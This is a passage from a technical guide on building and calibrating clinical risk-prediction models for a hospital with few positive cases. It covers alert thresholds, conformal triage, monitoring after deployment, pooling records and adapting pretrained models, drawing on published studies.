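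Evidence is mixed on whether silencing repeated alerts helps. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) reports that silencing removed 52% of unwanted alarms for high blood pressure without reducing recall. But when Tuttle and colleagues silenced the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert, its AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a useful later one. Different scoring methods may partly explain the conflicting results. The 2021 study credits only the first correct alarm, whereas an hourly analysis can count each silenced hour before sepsis as a miss, even if a doctor is already at the bedside.

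The cost formula assumes a single decision, but a model that runs every hour can still alert an hour later if it doesn't alert now, so waiting does less harm than missing the event altogether. The hospital can test several combinations of threshold and silencing period on past stays and compare how many events each one detects in time with how many alerts it produces.

### A threshold that promises to catch most events

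A hospital can also set the threshold by limiting the share of events it is willing to miss. Conformal prediction guarantees this limit on average for new patients like those used to set the threshold. In conformal triage, the system releases patients who look safe, flags those who look ill and refers the rest to a doctor.

To miss at most a share $\alpha$ of events, the method sorts the $n_1$ positives in the calibration data from highest to lowest score and sets the threshold at the score of the patient in position $\lceil(n_1+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $\alpha=10\%$ and only eight positives, the formula gives position nine, which does not exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee the limit on missed events and the system cannot release anyone as safe. The method needs at least nine positives for $\alpha=10\%$, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

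Our hospital's 15 validation positives are enough to set a threshold for a 10% target miss rate, but that threshold would be the score of the lowest-ranked positive, so it would depend on one patient. On average, the system would miss 6% of later events, but with one in 20 calibration sets of this size, it would miss more than 18%. If the hospital used half of the 15 positives to fit a correction and the other half to set the threshold, neither half would have the nine positives needed for the 10% target.

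In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years, into groups for correcting the risks, setting thresholds and testing. The group for setting thresholds had 31 patients and about seven deaths on average, and in 77% of splits it had fewer than nine deaths. With a separate threshold for deaths, the system released only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 96% of all patients for review.

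After an intercept correction, using a single threshold for everyone meant that far fewer patients needed review, only 43%, but the system released 39% of the patients who died. It still met its 90% guarantee, because its predictions covered the true outcome for 91% of patients. The guarantee applies to deaths and survivors together, so correct predictions for survivors can satisfy most of it. At a 1% event rate, a system could release every patient who goes on to have the event and still be right for 99% of patients.

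### Checks after deployment

A correction and a threshold that worked at the start can fail when patients, treatments or laboratory methods change. Checking three figures each month reveals most of these failures. In the table, we assume that our hospital has its 10,000 admissions in a year and alerts at a risk of 2%.

| Check | Normal month | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of predicted risks against number of events | 8 predicted, 3 to 14 observed | Risks that are too high or too low. A doubling shows within about three months, but a 20% error takes a year or more |
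| Number of alerts | About 100, give or take 20 | A change in the patients or the inputs, often within a month and before any outcomes are known |
| Precision | 1 to 9 true alerts in 100 | Poorer ranking or a lower event rate. A halving takes about six months to show |

A single month has too few events to estimate precision or calibration reliably, so running totals over several months are more useful. If alerts jump suddenly, the hospital should usually check the inputs first. In eICU, Uddin and colleagues found that hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in two units that differ by a factor of ten. Their network also ranked patients without a recorded coma score less accurately than those with one (an AUROC of 0.775, against 0.852), so the hospital should track missing inputs too.

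Alerts can distort the first and third checks. If doctors act on an alert and prevent the event, the alert counts as false and the predicted risk looks too high. A hospital that then lowers the predicted risks would suppress effective alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that the opposite can happen with sepsis, because its definition depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt. Running the model for a few months before switching on the alerts gives the hospital a baseline free of both effects.

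## Options for a hospital with too few positives

Correcting a network's predictions or changing its threshold can't make up for what it failed to learn from 100 positives. If our hospital's 10,000 admissions cover one year, it would need another nine years to reach 1,000 positives, and treatments would change in that time. The hospital can train on the data it has, pool its records with other hospitals, adapt a model trained elsewhere, or use a pretrained model with few or no local labels.

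| Option | What it needs | What it gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train locally | Nothing from outside | A model that fits local patients and local practice | The network memorizes the positives, and few remain for testing |
| Pool records | Agreements to share data, and the same definitions and units everywhere | Many more positives | Large hospitals dominate, and patterns that differ between hospitals average out |
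| Adapt a model | A model whose inputs the hospital can reproduce | Features learned from many more patients | Codes go missing, or local practice differs |
| Use a pretrained model with few or no labels | The model, and records in its format | A ranking before many outcomes are known | The risks can be at the wrong level, with few positives to correct them |

A model trained entirely elsewhere also leaves all 100 local positives free for testing and recalibration. Compared with using 15 positives, this cuts the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.069 to 0.027 and that of a Platt scaling slope from about 0.18 to 0.07. (To use the same patients for both purposes, the hospital has to cross-validate the correction.)

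### How much hospitals differ

A model trained elsewhere helps only if the patterns it learned also hold locally. They held only partly for the commercial sepsis model, which needed very different thresholds across sites, and for the Boston network whose predicted risks were too extreme in eICU.

Event rates can also differ a lot between hospitals. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, used the same definitions of eight outcomes for SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and for MIMIC-IV. In-hospital mortality was 0.6% at SickKids and 3.6% in MIMIC-IV. If nothing else differed, a model that predicted risks correctly for MIMIC-IV would predict odds of death about six times too high at SickKids.

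Some differences in outcome rates come from the researchers' choices rather than the hospitals. Guo and colleagues report a 30-day readmission rate of 0.6% in MIMIC-IV, while Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, report 20% for the same database. The two studies must have selected admissions or defined readmission very differently. A hospital should check how a study selected patients and defined outcomes before using its model or comparing results with it.

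The same outcome can also be harder to predict in one dataset than in another, even when the event rates are similar. In *SLICES*, Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) trained the same types of model separately on MIMIC-IV and eICU to predict death between 24 and 48 hours after admission to intensive care. The event rate was 1.6% to 1.7% in both, but a recurrent network had an AUPRC of 0.48 in MIMIC-IV and 0.40 in eICU.

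A model's measured AUROC can vary widely among small hospitals even when the model works equally well in all of them. If its true AUROC is 0.80 everywhere, hospitals with 1,000 admissions and 10 positives will typically measure anything from 0.63 to 0.97. A wide spread is therefore weak evidence that the model works better in some small hospitals than in others.

### Pooling patients who are only partly alike

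Pooling records from ten hospitals like ours would give 1,000 positives. Two intensive care studies pooled patients across diagnoses rather than hospitals, but the problem is similar because a small group has few outcomes of its own and the other patients are only partly like it.

For each diagnosis in eICU, Xu and colleagues compared a model trained on that diagnosis alone, a model trained on all diagnoses, and a transfer model. The transfer model starts from the pooled model's logit $\hat\eta(x)$ and adds a correction for diagnosis $k$:

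$$\text{logit}\,p_k(x)=\hat\eta(x)+\delta_k^{\top}\phi(x)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ lists the patient's characteristics and $\delta_k$ lists their extra coefficients. A penalty keeps these coefficients at zero unless the data from patients with that diagnosis provide enough evidence to change them.

One group had 75 deaths among 954 patients, with about 50 of those deaths available for training at a time. In this group, pooling raised XGBoost's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 and its AUPRC from 0.40 to 0.52. For three diagnoses with 514 to 1,363 deaths, pooling changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less. The transfer models ranked patients about as well as the pooled ones, except that the regression version's AUPRC in the small group fell from 0.44 to 0.35 and varied widely between test sets.

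Xu and colleagues report that the transfer models were better calibrated than the pooled models. But Xu and colleagues recalibrated each transfer model on patients with the diagnosis in question, while they recalibrated the pooled models on all patients. Recalibrating the pooled models separately for each diagnosis might have calibrated them just as well.

Pooling made otherwise useless models useful when there were even fewer patients. In *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied ten conditions that each affect fewer than one in 2,000 patients. In MIMIC-III, an LSTM trained only on patients with rare conditions predicted death within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.43, no better than chance. The same network trained on all conditions had an AUROC of 0.79. The same change raised RETAIN's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.77.

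The paper's own method, KnowRare, first trains an LSTM on all conditions to predict the next set of measurements, then continues training on the rare condition and the conditions most similar to it in diagnoses, measurements and drugs. KnowRare had an AUROC of 0.80 for death within 90 days, so simple pooling had already provided nearly all of the improvement. For death in intensive care in eICU, a transformer trained on all conditions had a slightly higher AUROC than KnowRare (0.77 against 0.76) but a lower AUPRC (0.64 against 0.71). For most outcomes, KnowRare worked best with the most similar 10% to 20% of conditions, and adding more made several eICU predictions worse.

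These outcomes were not rare among the patients tested. The LSTM that ranked patients no better than chance had an AUPRC of 0.34, which suggests that about a third of the patients died. The study is therefore evidence about very small patient samples, not low event rates.

Hospitals that pool their records can fit a model with a separate intercept for each hospital, so that one hospital's event rate does not raise or lower the risks predicted for another's patients. They first have to agree on units for each measurement, which the eICU hospitals had not done for C-reactive protein.

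### Adapting a model from Stanford

Hospitals that can't share records may still be able to share a trained model. Guo and colleagues tested a foundation model, a large model pretrained on unlabeled data for many later uses. The model, a transformer with 141 million parameters, was pretrained to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They used it unchanged to turn each record into a vector and trained only a penalized logistic regression on those vectors. In another version, they first continued the pretraining on local records. The baseline was boosted trees trained locally on counts of codes.

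Guo and colleagues tested how many labels each approach needs by training on samples of 2 to 1,024 patients, with 20 samples of each size. Half the patients in each sample were positive. When an outcome had too few positives for that, they used all of them and added negatives. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight outcomes.

| Training patients | SickKids: trees | Stanford model | With local pretraining | MIMIC-IV: trees | Stanford model | With local pretraining |
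|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.575 | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.559 | 0.676 | 0.739 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |
| All | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

With 128 patients, 64 of them positive, the locally pretrained version came within 0.01 of trees trained on all the data. That is nearly as many positives as the 70 in our hospital's training set. But the comparison underestimates local training, because a real hospital with 64 positives would also have thousands of negatives to learn from. The study also kept its validation sets at full size, about 5,700 patients at SickKids, which made its choice of settings more reliable than a small hospital's would be.

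Our hospital should expect results closer to those of the unchanged Stanford model, because local pretraining needed roughly 100,000 patients or more to match a model pretrained from scratch on all of a site's data. Pretraining from scratch is not an option either. The Stanford model outperformed models pretrained on 1% of SickKids's patients, and our hospital has fewer patients than that.

The outcome most like ours is severe hyponatremia (very low blood sodium) at SickKids, with 92 positives among 37,960 patients. Trees trained on all the local training data had an AUROC of 0.78, and the unchanged Stanford model had 0.93. The interval for the trees is wide, from 0.58 to 0.96, because the test set had only about 14 positives. But for long hospital stays, the local trees were better than the Stanford model at both sites. Length of stay probably depends more on local practice than sodium does.

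To use the Stanford model, a hospital has to translate its records into a common format. The model drops any codes outside its vocabulary, and at SickKids it processed about half as many coded events as a model pretrained there.

### Calibration with balanced samples

Half of each small sample was positive, so Guo and colleagues applied the correction for balanced data before calculating the ECE. This makes the ECE hard to interpret, because a model that has learned nothing and gives everyone a 50% risk will have that risk corrected to the event rate, which produces an ECE near zero. With 32 training patients in MIMIC-IV, the trees had an ECE of 0.004 and the Stanford model 0.012. But the trees' AUROC was only 0.57, against 0.73 for the Stanford model, so their lower ECE mostly means that they barely separated the patients.

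The correction assumes that half the training sample is positive, so it is wrong when the sample isn't balanced. About 64 hyponatremia patients were available for training at SickKids, so a sample of 1,024 contained roughly 64 positives and 960 negatives, and the correction makes the odds about 15 times too low. This may partly explain why the Stanford model's average ECE at SickKids rose from 0.008 with 256 patients to 0.014 with 1,024. A hospital should base the correction on the actual share of positives in its training sample.

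The results with all the training data don't need that correction. The Stanford model's average ECE was 0.005 at SickKids and 0.007 in MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.015 and 0.016 for the trees. For hyponatremia, which had an event rate of 0.2%, the trees had an ECE of 0.013, while predicting zero for everyone would have given 0.002.

### What the model learns before it sees labels

The Stanford model learned to predict the next code. Ill and colleagues compared three other pretraining objectives, using the same small transformer and the first 24 hours of intensive care. Masked reconstruction hides half of the hours and trains the network to fill in the measured values. Joint-embedding prediction also hides hours, but the network predicts an internal representation of them instead of the values. Contrastive pretraining makes two partial copies of each stay and pulls their representations together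 while pushing those of other stays away. (Unlike the contrastive losses described earlier, it does not use outcomes.)

When trained on 1% of the labels for death in hospital, in MIMIC-IV and eICU combined, the transformer pretrained with masked reconstruction had an AUPRC of 0.419. The same transformer had an AUPRC of 0.386 without pretraining, 0.377 with contrastive pretraining and 0.341 with joint-embedding prediction, so the last two objectives made its predictions worse. Masked reconstruction may have done better because it keeps more of the details that matter for a patient's risk, but the experiments don't establish the reason.

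The table compares masked reconstruction with no pretraining. The last column gives the average difference and, in brackets, its standard deviation over five repetitions.

| Outcome and data | Labeled stays | Deaths among them | AUPRC, no pretraining | AUPRC, pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, both databases | 1,443 | 153 | 0.386 | 0.419 | 0.033 (0.012) |
| Death in hospital, eICU | 920 | 82 | 0.355 | 0.385 | 0.029 (0.019) |
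| Death in hospital, MIMIC-IV | 522 | 66 | 0.439 | 0.446 | 0.008 (0.021) |
| Death at 24–48 hours, eICU | 4,601 | 65 | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.011 (0.015) |
| Death at 24–48 hours, MIMIC-IV | 2,609 | 37 | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.026 (0.041) |

The fourth row is closest to our hospital's training set of 7,000 admissions and 70 positives, and its gain is smaller than the variation between repetitions. The gain in the last row is larger but even less certain, because the training sets had only 31 to 43 deaths. When Ill and colleagues doubled the labels for that task, to about 80 deaths, pretraining lowered the AUPRC by 0.020. Pretraining did not reliably improve predictions of the rarer outcome, at least with this small network.

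In these tests, the pretraining data came from the same databases as the labeled stays and included 20 to 100 times as many patients. Our hospital doesn't have that many unlabeled patients, so it would need a model pretrained elsewhere. Ill and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU. For both mortality outcomes, networks pretrained on the other database had an AUPRC within 0.010 of networks pretrained on the same database. But all the networks were then trained on the full set of local labels, so the test doesn't show how well transfer works with 70 positives.

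They also did not measure calibration. They gave deaths a higher weight in the loss, which should raise the predicted odds about eightfold at an event rate of 1.6%. A hospital that follows their procedure needs to correct the predicted risks afterwards.

### Counting events in simulated futures

Models that simulate a patient's possible futures and count events need no labels for the outcome, but counting is imprecise. With $K$ futures and a true risk $p$, the standard error of the estimated risk is

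$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

even if the simulated futures are perfectly realistic. With 100 futures, the estimate can only be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. A patient with a risk of 0.1% has a 90% chance of an estimate of zero, and any other estimate is at least ten times too high. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the risk would take about 25,000 futures.

Counting also makes the ranking worse, because many patients tie. If one patient has a risk of 5% and another 0.5%, and each has 20 futures, their counts are equal 36% of the time.

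*EveryQuery* avoids the counting by training a model to take a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient will die before discharge, and output a single probability. The model is trained with ordinary cross-entropy on randomly chosen questions about patients whose later records are known, so its ideal output is the true risk. Related codes also share part of their representation, which could help with the rarest codes.

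The study compared this model with one that simulated 20 futures per patient, using data from MIMIC-IV, NWICU (an intensive care database from Northwestern in Chicago) and a large academic medical center. The published AUROCs, averaged by the outcome's event rate, are below, with the simulation model first.

| Event rate | MIMIC-IV | Academic medical center | NWICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0.70, 0.81 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.80 |
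| 2% to 10% | 0.73, 0.86 | 0.73, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Below 2% | 0.69, 0.88 | 0.67, 0.87 | No outcomes |

The advantage over the simulation model is large for rare outcomes, but most of it could come from simulating only 20 futures per patient. Suppose a simulation model's underlying risk scores were normally distributed and gave an AUROC of 0.87 at an event rate of 1%. Estimating each patient's risk by counting events in 20 simulated futures would lower the AUROC to about 0.71. Comparing the two models with several hundred futures per patient would show how much of the advantage remains.

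NWICU is the smallest of the three databases, with 24,000 patients, and the direct model had no significant advantage on its 27 selected outcomes. None of those outcomes was rarer than 2.6%, so we can't tell whether the model would have helped with rarer ones. Each database had its own model, and a hospital can reuse a model only if it records events with the same codes. For yes-or-no outcomes, the study reports AUROC but no measure of calibration.

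### A language model with 25 to 1,000 local labels

MedJev, a language model from Lee and colleagues, has nine billion parameters and runs on a laptop. It takes a patient's record as text and gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, without training on that outcome. In MIMIC-IV, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost trained on 1,000 local admissions, though the difference could be due to chance.

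Lee and colleagues had adapted the model using clinical notes from the same Boston hospital, so the result may overstate how well it would work elsewhere. The general language model they started from had an AUROC of 0.899 on the same patients, which suggests that most of the adapted model's ability to rank them does not depend on those notes.

The model's average predicted risk of death was 31%, but only 2.6% of the test patients died, and the ECE was 0.286. Lee and colleagues report that Platt scaling on 50 labeled admissions reduced the ECE to about 0.03. However, predicting zero risk for every patient would give an ECE of 0.026. At the event rate in the training data, 50 random admissions contain about one death on average, and a third of such samples contain none. The result shows that 50 labels are enough to stop the model from predicting a 31% risk on average, but not that its predicted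 risks are then accurate.

A hospital can refit the intercept on a whole year of past admissions rather than on a small labeled sample. With 100 events, the average predicted risk would still be off by about 10%.

Lee and colleagues also trained XGBoost and a regression on the words in the record, using 25 to 1,000 local labels. The last column gives the approximate number of positives among the labels that the better of these two models needed to match the language model's AUROC.

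| Outcome | Event rate | Labels needed | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival in the emergency department | 47% | 100 | 47 |
| Admission, predicted at triage | 37% | 200 | 74 |
| Stay longer than seven days | 22% | 200 | 43 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Death in hospital | 2.2% | More than 1,000 | More than 22 |

For the first four outcomes, local models matched the outside model once they had 43 to 200 positives. For death, the experiment stopped at about 22 positives, so we can't tell from it whether a local model would match the outside model with the 100 our hospital has. With more positives, local models did better than the outside model for admission and long stays, much as the trees did for long stays in the Stanford comparison. These outcomes depend partly on a hospital's own rules and free beds, which an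 outside model cannot learn.

### Choosing by the number of local positives

No study has tested a complete sequence of these choices. The limits in the table are judgments based on the results above and the earlier sections.

| Local positives | What to do | Supported by evidence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Run a borrowed model without alerts while collecting outcomes | The AUROC is too uncertain to tell a good model from a poor one | That waiting is better than alerting |
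| 10 to 50 | Use a borrowed model and refit only the intercept | About 15 positives can repair very wrong risks but may worsen good ones | That a change in the slope can wait |
| 50 to 200 | Add a small penalized correction to a borrowed model, and compare it with a penalized local regression | Borrowing helped with 64 and 75 positives, though pretraining gave mixed results with 65 to 80 | That simple models are the right competitors |
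| 200 to 1,000 | Also train boosted trees or a small network locally | Local models caught up with 43 to 200 positives for common outcomes | That the same holds for rare outcomes |
| More than 1,000 | Train locally, and try a pretrained model as a starting point | Pooling diagnoses no longer helped with 514 deaths or more, but the Stanford model still did on average | That a local model should be the default |

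With 100 positives, our hospital should first ask whether nearby hospitals can pool records with it or share a model. If it can borrow a model, it should run that model on all 10,000 past admissions, refit the intercept, and measure the AUROC and the calibration slope. It can then use cross-validation to test a ridge regression with about 15 predictors and a penalized correction to the borrowed model.

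Even if the AUROCs of two such models have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 0.017. A gain of less than about 0.03 could therefore easily be due to chance, and the hospital should then keep the model that is easier to run and check. If it can't borrow a suitable model, the ridge regression is a better starting point than a network trained on 70 positives.
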